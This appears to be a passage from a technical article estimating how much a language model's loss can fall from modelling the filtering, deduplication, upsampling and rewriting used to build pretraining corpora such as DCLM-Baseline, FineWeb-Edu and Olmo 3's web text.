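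The share of pieces differs from the share of documents if accepted documents are longer or shorter than rejected ones. For example, suppose a tenth of the documents pass, and accepted documents yield three pieces on average while rejected ones yield one. Then Z′ = 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. The ceiling is 1.39 nats per piece and 4.16 for an accepted document of three pieces, compared with 2.30 for an uncut document.

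A document of 8,192 tokens splits into four pieces, each filling a 2,048-token window. Suppose accepted and rejected documents are equally long, so that Z and Z′ are both 0.1, and the first piece is enough to make acceptance certain. The total gain then depends on what the three later pieces reveal by themselves.

| Context and evidence | Gain on first 2,048 tokens (nats) | Gain on each later 2,048 tokens (nats) | Total (nats) | Per token (nats) |
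|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document as context | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.00028 |
| Cut; later pieces reveal nothing | 2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | 0.00028 |
| Cut; later pieces raise h to 0.4 | 2.30 | 1.39 | 6.46 | 0.00079 |
| Cut; later pieces make acceptance certain | 2.30 | 2.30 | 9.21 | 0.00112 |

If the classifier reads only the opening of each page, a later piece gives only indirect evidence that the page was accepted, for instance by continuing the same lesson. A later piece can also have a negative gain. If half of an otherwise educational page is advertisements, a piece containing only advertisements may be less likely than average to come from an accepted document.

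Cutting a document into pieces can increase the gain because it makes the unfiltered predictor worse. Suppose a tenth of the pool is in English and the filter keeps only English. With the whole document as context, the unfiltered predictor has 2.30 nats of extra loss before the language is clear, and none after that. If the document is in four pieces, this extra loss occurs in each piece and totals 9.21 nats. The conditioned predictor doesn't have this extra loss, so its advantage grows from 2.30 to 9.21 nats. Its own total loss can still rise, because it also has less context.

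### Several documents in one window

Many web pages are shorter than a window. *SkyLadder* (2025) describes the usual solution of packing several documents into one sequence. If Z is 0.1, a window that holds four complete documents can gain at most 9.21 nats, or 2.30 per document. This equals the total for the most revealing document split into four pieces, but here the filter was applied separately to each of four documents.

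If the documents in a window are independent draws from the accepted corpus, packing does not change the ceiling for a complete document, whether or not a mask stops the network from using earlier documents as context. The earlier documents contain no information about the next one, so both ideal predictors would ignore them.

However, packing often cuts documents too. *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities* (2025) describes packing and truncating documents to fit the context window. *Building a Strong Instruction Language Model for a Less-Resourced Language* (2026) describes a training framework that fills the end of a window with the beginning of the next document and puts the rest in another window, without a start-of-text marker. Joining all the documents into one stream and cutting it every 2,048 tokens gives a document of 1,235 tokens, the average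 Mansour and Heckel found for DCLM-Baseline, about a 60% chance of being split. Documents of this length yield 1.6 pieces on average. Even in a corpus of fairly short documents, many can therefore gain more than −ln Z.

The measured gain also depends on whether the loss includes the first token. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) notes that the standard training loss starts at the second token unless a start marker comes before the first. In the example with the favoured first word, leaving the first word out of the loss would lower the average gain from 2.30 nats to 1.47. Documents that begin with another word would still appear to gain 3.69 nats, well above the ceiling, because the measurement would omit what they lose on the first word.

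In a packed window, the model can be scored on predicting the first token of one document from the last token of the previous one. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), which describes the training of a Turkish language model, warns that blocking attention between documents does not remove this prediction from the loss, and recommends excluding it. Excluding it also excludes any gain on the first token, unless each document has its own start marker.

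Packing can make a larger difference for a network trained on both filtered and unfiltered text. Suppose each window contains documents from only one of the two sources, and the network initially assigns the sources equal probability. With Z = 0.1, each accepted document multiplies the odds in favour of the filtered source by ten. If the network predicts ideally, it gains 1.70 nats on the first accepted document in a window, 2.22 on the second and 2.29 on the third. If a mask blocks attention between documents, the network can't use earlier documents to infer the source, so it gains only 1.70 nats on each.

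## Estimating the ceiling for DCLM-Baseline, FineWeb-Edu and other corpora

Estimating the ceiling for a real corpus takes four steps:

1. Choose the pool.
2. Find Z, the share of the pool's documents that the filter accepts.
3. Calculate −ln Z, which is the ceiling in nats per document.
4. Divide by L, the mean length of the accepted documents in tokens.

ceiling per token = −ln Z / L

Published figures seldom fit this formula neatly, because many corpus builders report tokens instead of documents and start counting at different points in the pipeline.

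### Choosing the pool

A corpus's ceiling depends on the pool it is compared with. DCLM-Baseline contains about 1.4% of the documents in its source crawl, which gives a ceiling of 4.27 nats. Compared with the documents that remained after the early cleaning stages, of which it contains about a tenth, the ceiling is 2.28 nats.

When the pool is the raw crawl, the unfiltered predictor spreads its probability over text in every language, including the error messages and stock tickers that Li and colleagues list among the debris of web pages. It already concentrates its probability on English prose if the pool is the cleaned text, so the conditioned predictor's only advantage is that it also accounts for which documents the classifier selects. The pool used to estimate a quality classifier's contribution should therefore be the documents it scored.

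The language of a corpus can account for much of its ceiling. Suppose a German corpus keeps 0.08% of the documents in a crawl, so its ceiling is 7.1 nats. If 5% of the crawl is in German, language alone accounts for 3.0 of those nats, and the ceiling relative to German text is 4.1 nats.

Even a raw crawl is a selection. Li and colleagues used Common Crawl's archives from 2013 to 2022 and left out later ones, partly to avoid large amounts of text written by language models. Common Crawl doesn't reach the whole web, and it excludes pages whose owners have opted out. Nobody knows the acceptance probability of these earlier selections, so a ceiling is always relative to a particular pool.

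### Finding the share of documents that pass

Anyone with access to the pool can estimate Z by running the filter on a random sample. A sample of 10,000 documents is usually enough. If the true Z is 0.014, about 140 of them will pass, with a standard error of about 8%. An error of that size changes the ceiling by only 0.08 nats, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of Z.

Most readers have to rely on published rates. In a multi-stage pipeline, the rates multiply and the ceilings add, but only if each rate is measured on the documents that the previous stage kept. The three rules that Penedo and colleagues devised for FineWeb show why this condition matters. The table gives the share of tokens that each rule removed from the same text, a 2019 crawl snapshot.

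| A document fails if | Tokens removed | −ln(share kept) |
|---|---|---|
| at most 12% of its lines end in punctuation | 10.14% | 0.107 |
| at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines | 12.47% | 0.133 |
| at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters | 3.73% | 0.038 |
| any of these is true | about 22% | 0.25 |

Adding the first three values gives 0.28 nats, which is too high because some documents break more than one rule, so the correct value comes from the combined rate.

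These percentages also count tokens, and a share of tokens equals a share of documents only if the accepted documents are as long, on average, as those in the pool. Otherwise the rate needs a correction:

share of documents = share of tokens × mean length in the pool / mean length of accepted documents

For example, if a filter keeps 10% of the tokens and the documents it keeps are twice as long as average, it keeps only 5% of the documents. The ceiling is then 3.00 nats, rather than the 2.30 nats calculated from the token fraction.

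### Dividing by the length

Per-token loss is an average over tokens, so long documents affect it more than short ones. The per-token gain for a whole corpus is the total gain divided by the total number of tokens, which equals −ln Z divided by the mean document length.

Suppose Z is 0.1 and two accepted documents have 100 and 1,900 tokens. Each gains 2.30 nats, so together they gain 4.61 nats over 2,000 tokens, or 0.0023 per token. Averaging the two documents' per-token gains, 0.023 and 0.0012, gives 0.012, which is about five times too high because the short document has as much weight as the long one.

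The estimate should divide by the mean document length rather than the median, because a few very long documents hold a large share of the tokens. In a sample of Li and colleagues' text taken after the heuristic rules and deduplication, the mean was 836 tokens and the median 456, so dividing by the median would nearly double the estimate.

The length of a page also depends on the program that extracts its text. Li and colleagues ran three extractors on a sample of about 900,000 pages:

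| Extractor | Mean characters | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|
| trafilatura | 2,901 | 1,179 |
| resiliparse | 3,227 | 1,329 |
| Common Crawl's ready-made text | 6,580 | 2,824 |

The ready-made text is longer because it includes navigation bars and copyright notices. If a filter accepted the same pages in each version, the ceiling per document would be the same, but the ready-made text's ceiling per token would be less than half that of the other two.

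Similarly, a tokenizer that splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens raises the per-token ceiling by 11%. The token counts for DCLM-Baseline come from the GPT-NeoX tokenizer and those for FineWeb from the GPT-2 tokenizer, so small differences between the two corpora's estimates mean little. All the estimates assume that the model reads each document whole. Cutting documents into windows can raise the gain.

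### DCLM-Baseline

Li and colleagues started from a pool of 200 billion documents containing 240 trillion tokens. A diagram in their paper shows the share of those documents left after each stage.

| Stage | Share of pool remaining | Share passing this stage | Ceiling (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heuristic rules | 19.9% | 19.9% | 1.61 |
| Deduplication | 13.7% | 68.8% | 0.37 |
| Quality classifier | 1.4% | 10.2% | 2.28 |
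| Whole pipeline | 1.4% | 1.4% | 4.27 |

The value for deduplication makes the total match the published counts, but it is not a true ceiling, because whether a document survives deduplication depends on the other documents in the crawl. The heuristic rules and the classifier together account for 3.90 nats.

The heuristic rules reproduce those of RefinedWeb, an earlier corpus that also came entirely from Common Crawl. Li and colleagues adopted them because RefinedWeb produced the best models of the four existing corpora they compared. The diagram shows the heuristic cleaning as six steps, which remove 50.8%, 9.6%, 9.0%, 7.9%, 2.0% and 0.8% of the original documents. These add up to the missing 80.1%.

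The largest step is probably the language filter, since the corpus is in English and the crawl is multilingual. If so, its contribution to the ceiling depends on its place in the order. As the first of the six steps, it would keep 49.2% of the documents and contribute 0.71 nats. As the last, it would keep 28% of the documents that reached it and contribute 1.27 nats. The total for the six steps is 1.61 nats in any order.

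DCLM-Baseline's language filter is more likely to come early in the pipeline, because FineWeb's pipeline, which also borrows from RefinedWeb, applies its language classifier straight after a URL blocklist. If about half the pool is in English, the ceiling for DCLM-Baseline relative to English text is about 3.6 nats.

DCLM-Baseline also excludes pages from blocklisted domains and pages with forbidden strings in their URLs, so the average gain from the text alone must be somewhat below the ceiling.

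Li and colleagues trained the quality classifier with fastText, a simple and fast program, on about 200,000 good examples and as many random web pages. They took 100,000 of the good examples from the instruction collection OpenHermes 2.5. The rest were questions from the forum r/ExplainLikeImFive, each joined to its highest-rated answer. They used only questions with at least three comments and a best answer that scored at least 5.

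The random web pages came from an earlier version of DCLM's RefinedWeb reproduction, so they had already passed the heuristic rules. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish the good examples from fairly clean web text rather than from the raw crawl.

Li and colleagues kept the highest-scoring 10% of documents, which gives a ceiling of 2.30 nats. The table lists 2.28 only because the published percentages are rounded.

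A percentile threshold fixes the ceiling regardless of what the classifier has learned. Li and colleagues also trained classifiers with Wikipedia, OpenWebText2, and an imitation of GPT-3's reference data as the good examples. All of them kept the top 10%, so all had the same ceiling of 2.30 nats, even though they selected different documents and the models trained on those documents differed in quality. Thresholds of 15% and 20% would lower the ceiling to 1.90 and 1.61 nats.

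The group also tried keeping the top fifth of documents by PageRank, which measures how prominent a website is in the network of links. The ceiling for this filter is also 1.61 nats, but a language model would probably gain much less, because a page's text is weak evidence of who links to its site.

DCLM-Baseline has 3.8 trillion tokens in about 3.2 billion documents, or about 1,190 tokens per document. The ceiling on the gain from modelling the whole pipeline is therefore about 0.0036 nats per token. The classifier accounts for 0.0019 of this, the heuristic rules for 0.0014 and deduplication for 0.0003.

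The published counts do not quite agree. Keeping 1.4% of 200 billion documents would leave 2.8 billion, not the published 3.2 billion. Rounding in the percentage can't explain the whole difference, because even 1.45% would leave only 2.9 billion. But the pool size is also a round number, and a pool of about 225 billion documents would reconcile the figures. The percentages may also come from a slightly different run of the pipeline.

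The discrepancy has little effect on the ceiling. Dividing 3.2 billion by 200 billion gives a Z of 1.6% and a ceiling of 4.14 nats, 0.13 nats lower. The mean document length has a larger effect on the ceiling per token. The corpus's dataset card, the DCLM Team's *DCLM-baseline*, gives rounded totals of 4 trillion tokens and 3 billion documents, which imply a mean of 1,330 tokens. At that length, 4.27 nats per document is 0.0032 nats per token, compared with 0.0035 at Mansour and Heckel's average of 1,235 tokens.

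Token counts are misleading, even though they give almost the same result as document counts for the pipeline as a whole. DCLM-Baseline contains 1.6% of the pool's tokens and 1.6% of its documents (3.2 billion of 200 billion), but these percentages match only because two changes in length happen to cancel.

| Text | Mean tokens per document |
|---|---|
| Pool | 1,200 |
| Sample after heuristic rules | 883 |
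| Same sample after deduplication | 836 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 1,190 |

The heuristic stage leaves shorter documents, and the classifier then favours longer ones. If the deduplicated sample is typical, the documents that the classifier accepts are about 1.4 times as long as those it chooses from, so the top 10% of documents would hold about 14% of the tokens. Estimating the classifier's ceiling from the share of tokens kept, rather than the share of documents, would give 1.95 nats instead of 2.30.

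### FineWeb-Edu

Penedo and colleagues trained FineWeb-Edu's classifier on a language model's grades rather than on a collection of good examples. They drew 460,000 pages at random from one snapshot of the crawl and had Llama-3-70B-Instruct grade them.

The prompt used an additive scale, on which the model scores one criterion at a time and adds up the points. It also instructed the model to focus on primary and middle school knowledge, so that it would not give the highest grades to very technical pages, such as research paper abstracts.

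The smaller model that imitates these grades uses an embedding model to turn a text into a list of numbers and a linear regression to turn those numbers into a score. Penedo and colleagues fitted the regression to 410,000 of the grades, leaving the embedding model unchanged, and used the other 50,000 to choose the best version. Even with this small classifier, scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 processors.

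Penedo and colleagues rounded the classifier's scores to whole numbers before applying the minimum of 3, so a page needs an unrounded score of only about 2.5 to enter FineWeb-Edu. On the 50,000 pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 82%. F1 is high only if the classifier finds most of the pages graded 3 or more and accepts few others.

With a fixed minimum score, the acceptance probability depends on how much educational text the pool contains, so it may vary from one snapshot to the next. The developers tried several minimum scores and chose 3 as the best compromise between benchmarks.

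FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, or 8.7%, which would give a ceiling of 2.45 nats if documents and tokens survived at the same rate. The developers also released a larger version with a threshold of 2, which keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36%, for a ceiling of 1.02 nats on the same assumption. Raising the threshold from 2 to 3 therefore adds 1.42 nats.

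These are token rates, and converting them to document rates requires document counts for the same versions of both datasets. Both have grown since their original release as the developers added new snapshots, so dividing a current row count by an older one would mix different pools.

Calculating a range is safer. Z is 8.7% if FineWeb-Edu's documents are as long as FineWeb's on average, and 5.8% if they are 1.5 times as long, which is slightly more than the ratio of 1.4 for DCLM's classifier. The table shows how the ceiling depends on this ratio and on the mean length of a FineWeb-Edu document. A mean of 1,000 to 1,200 tokens is a reasonable assumption.

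| Length relative to FineWeb | Z | Nats per document | Nats per token, mean of 1,000 | Nats per token, mean of 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 times | 8.7% | 2.45 | 0.0024 | 0.0020 |
| 1.25 times | 6.9% | 2.67 | 0.0027 | 0.0022 |
| 1.5 times | 5.8% | 2.85 | 0.0029 | 0.0024 |

The result is roughly 0.0025 nats per token, plus or minus about 0.0005. That is slightly more than the 0.0019 for DCLM-Baseline's classifier, but a different mean length could reverse the order.

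FineWeb is itself heavily filtered, so a ceiling relative to the raw crawl would be considerably higher. Penedo and colleagues report how many tokens remained at several stages of its production.

| Stage | Tokens remaining | Share kept | −ln(share kept) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base filtering | 36 trillion | not given | |
| Deduplication | 20 trillion | 56% | 0.59 |
| Further heuristic rules | 15 trillion | 75% | 0.29 |
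| Educational classifier | 1.3 trillion | 8.7% | 2.45 |
| From 36 trillion to 1.3 trillion | | 3.6% | 3.32 |

The base filtering consists of the address blocklist, the language filter, and rules about quality and repetition from MassiveText, an earlier corpus. The further rules are several from C4 and three that Penedo and colleagues devised.

The rules from C4 removed about 7% of the tokens in the 2019 snapshot, and the three new ones about 22%. If each set removed the same share with or without the other, together they would leave about 73%, close to the 75% for the whole of FineWeb. The developers rejected another C4 rule, which deletes lines without a final punctuation mark, because it alone would have removed about 30% of the tokens.

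One can extend the estimate back to the raw crawl by borrowing the rate for the heuristic stage of DCLM-Baseline, which follows the same earlier corpus. That stage kept 19.9% of the documents, which corresponds to 1.61 nats. Adding this to 3.32 gives about 4.9 nats for FineWeb-Edu, or 5.3 if its documents are 1.5 times as long as FineWeb's. Leaving out deduplication lowers both figures by 0.59. The estimate is rough because the two groups used different text extractors and snapshots, and because most of FineWeb's rates count tokens. Still, DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu appear similarly selective when measured from the same starting point.

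### How the corpora compare

Document counts are also available for the web text used to train Olmo 3, a family of open models that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025. The language filter and heuristic rules reduced 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, an acceptance probability of 15.3%. The ceiling for these stages is 1.88 nats, slightly higher than the 1.61 nats for the equivalent stage of DCLM-Baseline. The final training mixture also repeats some documents more often than others, and a ceiling for accept-or-reject filters does not cover the effect of this repetition.

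| Pool | Accepted corpus | Z | Nats per document | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw crawl | DCLM-Baseline after heuristic rules | 19.9% | 1.61 | 0.0018 |
| Raw crawl | Olmo 3 web text after language and heuristic rules | 15.3% | 1.88 | about 0.002 |
| Raw crawl | DCLM-Baseline | 1.4% | 4.27 | 0.0032–0.0036 |
| Raw crawl | FineWeb-Edu | 0.5–0.7% | 4.9–5.3 | 0.004–0.005 |
| Deduplicated English text | DCLM-Baseline | 10.2% | 2.28 | 0.0019 |
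| FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu, threshold 3 | 5.8–8.7% | 2.45–2.85 | 0.0020–0.0029 |
| FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu, threshold 2 | about 36% | about 1.0 | about 0.001 |

The first row uses a mean document length of 883 tokens, from Li and colleagues' sample, and the second uses the same length as an assumption for Olmo 3. The last row uses an assumed mean of 1,000 tokens and treats the token rate as a document rate. The estimates that compare complete corpora with the raw crawl include the effect of deduplication.

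The acceptance probabilities in the table differ by a factor of about 70, but the ceilings per token differ by a factor of only about five, because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of the acceptance probability and the mean document lengths are all close to 1,000 tokens. At that length, a ceiling of 0.01 nats per token is 10 nats per document, which would require a filter that accepts about one document in 22,000.

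A corpus of much shorter documents could reach that level more easily. If its documents averaged 200 tokens, a filter that accepted 13.5% of them would give a ceiling of 0.01 nats per token. Estimates for web pages therefore do not apply to collections of short messages or product reviews.

### How strict a filter can be

The amount of training text a model needs limits how strict the filter can be. DCLM is a competition as well as a corpus, and its organisers had to consider this limit. Participants select documents from a fixed-size pool and train a fixed-size model on them.

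| Model parameters | Training tokens | Tokens in pool |
|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 469 billion |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 1.64 trillion |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 3.18 trillion |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 7.85 trillion |
| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 15.7 trillion |

In each case the pool contains about 57 times as many tokens as the model will train on. A participant must therefore keep at least 1.75% of the tokens to avoid repeating text. If accepted documents are of average length, the ceiling for such a filter is at most 4.04 nats. DCLM-Baseline, with 1.6% of the pool's tokens, is close to this limit.

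Li and colleagues deliberately limited the size of the smaller pools. If participants could choose the 8.2 billion tokens for the smallest model from the largest pool, they could use filters that keep less than 0.1% of the text. Such a filter could have a ceiling of up to 7.6 nats, but it could not supply the trillions of tokens a large model needs.

In the same calculation for the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, the highest possible ceiling falls as training runs grow. This assumes that the model trains on each document once and that accepted documents have the pool's average length of 1,200 tokens.

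| Training tokens needed | Smallest share of pool | Highest ceiling (nats per document) | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 276 billion | 0.12% | 6.8 | 0.0056 |
| 1 trillion | 0.42% | 5.5 | 0.0046 |
| 3.8 trillion | 1.6% | 4.1 | 0.0035 |
| 15 trillion | 6.3% | 2.8 | 0.0023 |

The last row is the amount of text on which Meta trained Llama 3 8B. A filter as strict as DCLM-Baseline's would leave too little of this pool for a developer who needs that much text, unless the model sees the same documents several times. Training for four passes would allow a filter four times as strict, which adds 1.39 nats to the ceiling. Doubling the size of the pool would allow one twice as strict and add 0.69 nats.

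## Deduplication, upsampling and other selection that is not accept or reject

A hard filter accepts or rejects each document on its own, whereas deduplication compares documents with one another. Some corpus builders also repeat the better documents, edit them or attach labels to them. A modified bound still holds for copies, weights and labels, but no retention rate gives a bound for edited text.

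### Exact copies

Take a pool of 1,000 documents, made up of 500 unique texts and one text with 500 copies. Deduplication keeps one copy of each text, which leaves 501 documents, so Z is 0.501. Any of n identical copies could be the one that stays, so each can count as a document that passes with probability 1/n. The formula for noisy acceptance then becomes

gain = −ln n − ln Z

| Text | Share of pool | Share of accepted corpus | Gain (nats) |
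|---|---|---|---|
| Each unique text | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.69 |
| The copied text | 0.5 | 0.002 | −5.52 |
| Average over accepted documents | | | 0.68 |

No text can gain more than −ln Z, because 1/n is at most 1. On this approximation, the 0.37 nats for DCLM-Baseline's deduplication stage is a ceiling on the gain for any text, and the average gain must be lower.

The gain depends on how unevenly the copies are spread across texts. Z is the number of distinct texts divided by the number of documents, so −ln Z is the logarithm of the mean number of copies. The loss on a text falls if it has fewer copies than the mean. If every text had three copies, deduplication would remove two thirds of the pool, but the gain would be zero.

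*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing exact copies reduced its web text from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. Each text therefore had about three copies on average, so the gain is at most 1.11 nats. If nine texts in ten had only one copy, the others would need about 21 copies each to produce that mean, and the average gain would be 0.80 nats.

The approximation treats the surviving documents as independent draws, but they are not independent, because a text can appear only once in a deduplicated corpus. In the example, a predictor that had a list of all 501 texts and tracked which ones had appeared could predict the last document with certainty. Over the whole corpus, this tracking would reduce its loss by a further 0.99 nats per document, raising the average gain to 1.67 nats, well above the ceiling. A model of web text spreads its probability over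 far more texts than people have written, so it would normally gain much less by ruling out those that had already appeared.

### Near-copies, shards and snapshots

Most pipelines also remove documents that are similar but not identical. FineWeb's method keeps a random member of each group of near-copies, so the formula still works if n is the size of the group.

Group sizes depend partly on chance, because the method compares hashes instead of full texts. According to Penedo and colleagues, two documents have a 56% chance of matching at a similarity of 0.70, 77% at 0.75 and 98.8% at 0.85. Two documents can also end up in the same group without matching each other, because each matches a third. Errors in n have a limited effect on the gain, since doubling n lowers it by only 0.69 nats.

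Olmo 3's fuzzy deduplication keeps the most recently crawled version of a page instead of a random one. If five versions differ only in the year in the footer, it almost certainly keeps the newest and discards the others. A predictor that uses the year therefore gains almost the full −ln Z on the surviving version, and the other four reduce that gain little or not at all.

DCLM-Baseline's method fits the approximation less well. Li and colleagues used a Bloom filter, a compact record of a set that never misses a member but sometimes reports an item that was never added. Their program goes through the documents in turn and records the short word sequences in each. It deletes a paragraph if too many of its sequences are already recorded, and the whole document if too many of the document's sequences are.

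If the documents come in random order, each of n exact copies has the same chance of being first, and 1/n is again a fair estimate. But the program compares each document with everything before it taken together, so a page of quotations from many different sites could fail without having a near-copy anywhere. The page's chance of passing also falls as the record fills up. The program also deletes paragraphs from many of the documents it keeps.

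Sharding, which divides a corpus into batches for separate processing, lets many near-copies through. Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies across the whole corpus but looked for near-copies only within each of 32 shards. If documents are assigned to shards at random, two near-copies have a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same shard. The table shows the effect on groups of near-copies of different sizes, assuming that the program finds every match within a shard.

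| Near-copies in pool | Expected survivors with 32 shards | Term that replaces −ln n (nats) | −ln n without shards (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 | −0.02 | −0.69 |
| 32 | 20.4 | −0.45 | −3.47 |
| 1,000 | 32 | −3.44 | −6.91 |

Sharding therefore makes little difference to Z if most near-copies are in very large groups, and a great deal if most are in pairs.

Deduplicating each crawl snapshot separately has a similar effect, because the crawler returns to the same pages. If a text has k copies in each of s snapshots, s copies remain, so the deduction is ln k instead of ln(ks). For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues removed exact copies within each snapshot and then across all of them. The first pass removed 24% of the documents, for a ceiling of 0.27 nats. The second removed another 43% of the original documents and raised the ceiling to 1.11 nats.

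For FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues tried deduplicating within snapshots and across them. Deduplicating across snapshots left only 4 of the 36 trillion tokens. If documents survived at the same rate as tokens, the ceiling is 0.59 nats for deduplication within snapshots and 2.20 nats for deduplication across them.

The developers chose the first, because the stricter version hardly improved their models. In that version, they started with the newest snapshot and worked backwards, keeping an old page only if nothing newer matched it. This removed about 90% of the text in a snapshot from 2013, and a model trained on the remaining text did worse than one trained on the removed text. The remaining text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. The number of copies of a page was therefore related to its content, so a predictor could estimate part of the deduplication gain from the text.

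### Repeating the better documents

Ettinger and colleagues also consider having many copies a weak sign of a document's quality. But they removed as many duplicates as they could, then repeated the documents that their quality classifier scored highest.

If a builder includes documents in proportion to a weight w, the corpus has the distribution q(x) = p(x) w(x) / w̄, where w̄ is the mean weight over the pool. It follows that

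gain = ln w(x) − ln w̄ ≤ ln(largest weight / w̄)

A hard filter uses weights of 0 and 1, so w̄ equals Z. Deduplication uses weights of 1/n. The editor who balanced "cheap tea" and "green tea" in the pool of two-word documents in effect used weights of 1 and 3/7, with 0 for the rejected documents. The mean weight is then 0.30 and the bound is 1.20 nats. The average gain of 0.78 nats is within this bound, although it exceeded the hard filter's ceiling.

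The ceiling depends only on relative weights, so it is still 2.30 nats if a builder keeps the best tenth of the pool and repeats all of it five times.

Ettinger and colleagues describe drawing 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion. A hard cut-off would take the best quarter once, and every selected document would gain 1.39 nats. Another option is to take three copies of the best 5% and one copy of the next 10%. If documents are equally long, the mean weight across the pool is 0.25 in both cases, so a document that appears once still gains 1.39 nats. A document that appears three times gains 2.48 nats, and the average, counting each copy, is 2.05.

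For Olmo 3 itself, the developers divided the web text into 24 topics and ranked the documents in each by quality. Within a topic, the number of copies depends on a document's quality percentile x, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is zero below 0.4, and above that it follows the curve

copies = C (x − 0.4)ᵏ e^(λ(x − 0.4))

A program chooses C, k and λ for each topic so that the curve yields the required number of tokens and the best 5% of documents appear at most seven times on average.

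The web pool has 8.14 trillion tokens and the training mix takes 4.51 trillion from it, or 0.55 copies of each token on average. If we treat all topics as one and all documents as equally long, a curve with k = 1 and λ of about 18 has this average and just reaches the limit of seven copies.

| Quality percentile | Copies | Share of training mix | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95–100 | 7.0 | 63% | 2.54 |
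| 90–95 | 2.6 | 23% | 1.54 |
| 85–90 | 0.95 | 9% | 0.54 |
| 80–85 | 0.35 | 3% | −0.47 |
| 40–80 | 0.02 | 2% | about −2.0 |
| 0–40 | 0 | 0% | |

The average gain is 1.96 nats, the same as for a hard filter that keeps 14% of documents. A hard cut-off that took the same number of tokens without repeating any would keep the best 55% and have a ceiling of 0.59 nats. The curve in the table is steep. With λ at zero, it becomes a straight line from the 40th percentile upwards, and the average gain falls to 0.70 nats. The curves for real topics vary because the developers wanted more text on some subjects, such as science and software, than on others.

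Documents in the mix are longer than those in the pool, which raises the bound. The web part of the mix has 3.15 billion documents, against 9.67 billion in the pool. The count for the mix probably includes repeats, because the same table lists three times as many code documents in the mix as in the pool. If so, the mean weight per document is 0.33, and the bound is ln(7/0.33), or 3.07 nats per document. Documents in the mix average about 1,430 tokens, so this is 0.0021 nats per token, close to the 0.0019 for DCLM-Baseline's classifier.

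Ettinger and colleagues compared the curve with hard cut-offs by training billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, repeating documents as often as the full training run would. They measured loss on benchmark text in bits per byte, where lower is better. The ceilings in the table are calculated from the share of the pool that each method keeps, or from the limit of seven copies.

| Selection | Copies | Ceiling (nats) | Questions | Maths | Code |
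|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best 50% | 1.1 | 0.69 | 1.042 | 0.863 | 0.943 |
| Best 30% | 1.8 | 1.20 | 1.031 | 0.870 | 0.880 |
| Best 10% | 5.6 | 2.30 | 1.041 | 0.858 | 0.939 |
| Best 5% | 11.1 | 3.00 | 1.065 | 0.843 | 0.930 |
| Olmo 3's curve | up to 7 | 2.54 | 1.000 | 0.740 | 0.719 |

The curve gave the lowest loss on all three kinds of benchmark text, although its ceiling is lower than that of the strictest cut-off. Among the cut-offs, a higher ceiling did not reliably go with a lower loss. However, the ceiling concerns loss on the training distribution, not on benchmark text.

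### Edited and rewritten text

When a program edits documents, several originals can turn into the same final text. The conditioned predictor gives that text the combined probability of all of them, while the unfiltered predictor counts only the documents that already looked that way. If no document is rejected, the gain is

gain = −ln(share of the originals that needed no editing)

In the earlier example of a program that deletes a line of links, 5% of the original pages had no such line, so the gain was −ln 0.05, or 3.0 nats. This share does not depend on the retention rate and can be arbitrarily small.

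The ceiling does not hold for steps that edit documents, such as the masking of e-mail addresses and public IP addresses that FineWeb's developers did before release. Masking rejects no documents, so Z is 1 and the ceiling would be zero, but modelling it can still reduce loss. Suppose the program replaces every e-mail address with the same dummy address, and only one page in a million originally had the dummy address at that point. A predictor that models the masking would save 13.8 nats on a page with one masked address, more than three times the ceiling for the whole DCLM-Baseline pipeline. If the dummy address never occurred in the pool, the gain would be infinite.

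Deleting repeated passages can also change a corpus a great deal while removing few documents. In the last stage of deduplication for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues cut out repeats of passages of at least 500 bytes. This removed 14% of the text but reduced the number of documents only from 9.8 to 9.7 billion. The document counts alone suggest that modelling this stage could save at most 0.01 nats per document, but each cut can leave a sentence that breaks off and continues as something else, which is unlikely in the pool. Allowing for such breaks could easily save several nats per cut, although even a predictor that models the cuts can't predict exactly where they fall.

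Rewriting by a language model takes the text furthest from the pool. Nemotron-CC, a corpus based on Common Crawl, includes synthetic text in several formats, such as question-and-answer pairs and lists of knowledge. Ettinger and colleagues tested these for midtraining, a shorter stage that follows the main training run. They used only the question-and-answer pairs, because the other formats they tested did worse than natural text. They also had the model Qwen3 rewrite 9.6 billion tokens of mathematical web pages into 5.6 billion. An earlier project got only 2.3 billion from the same source with a Llama model, a difference that Ettinger and colleagues attribute to Qwen3 being "chattier".

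Modelling a hard filter can save only a limited amount of loss per document, however long the document is. The gain from modelling rewritten text can grow with every sentence, because the writing model's habits affect all of it. The Nemotron-CC question-and-answer documents average about 500 tokens. If knowing the model's style saved 0.1 nats per token, it would save 50 nats on such a document. A hard filter would have to accept fewer than one document in 10²¹ to allow a gain of that size. Even a very low retention rate for the source pages therefore wouldn't give a useful limit on the gain from rewritten text. More than half of the tokens in Olmo 3's midtraining mix are synthetic, so ceilings like those calculated for DCLM-Baseline apply only to the rest.

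### Labels supplied with the text

A developer can also put a label before each document, such as a quality tag or a web address, and leave the label out of the loss. The model then learns something about the document without having to predict it. For an ideal predictor, Bayes' rule gives the saving on a document x with label l:

gain = ln P(l | x) − ln P(l)

The gain is at most −ln P(l), so the average gain is at most the entropy of the label. With two labels, this entropy is highest when they are equally common, at 0.69 nats.

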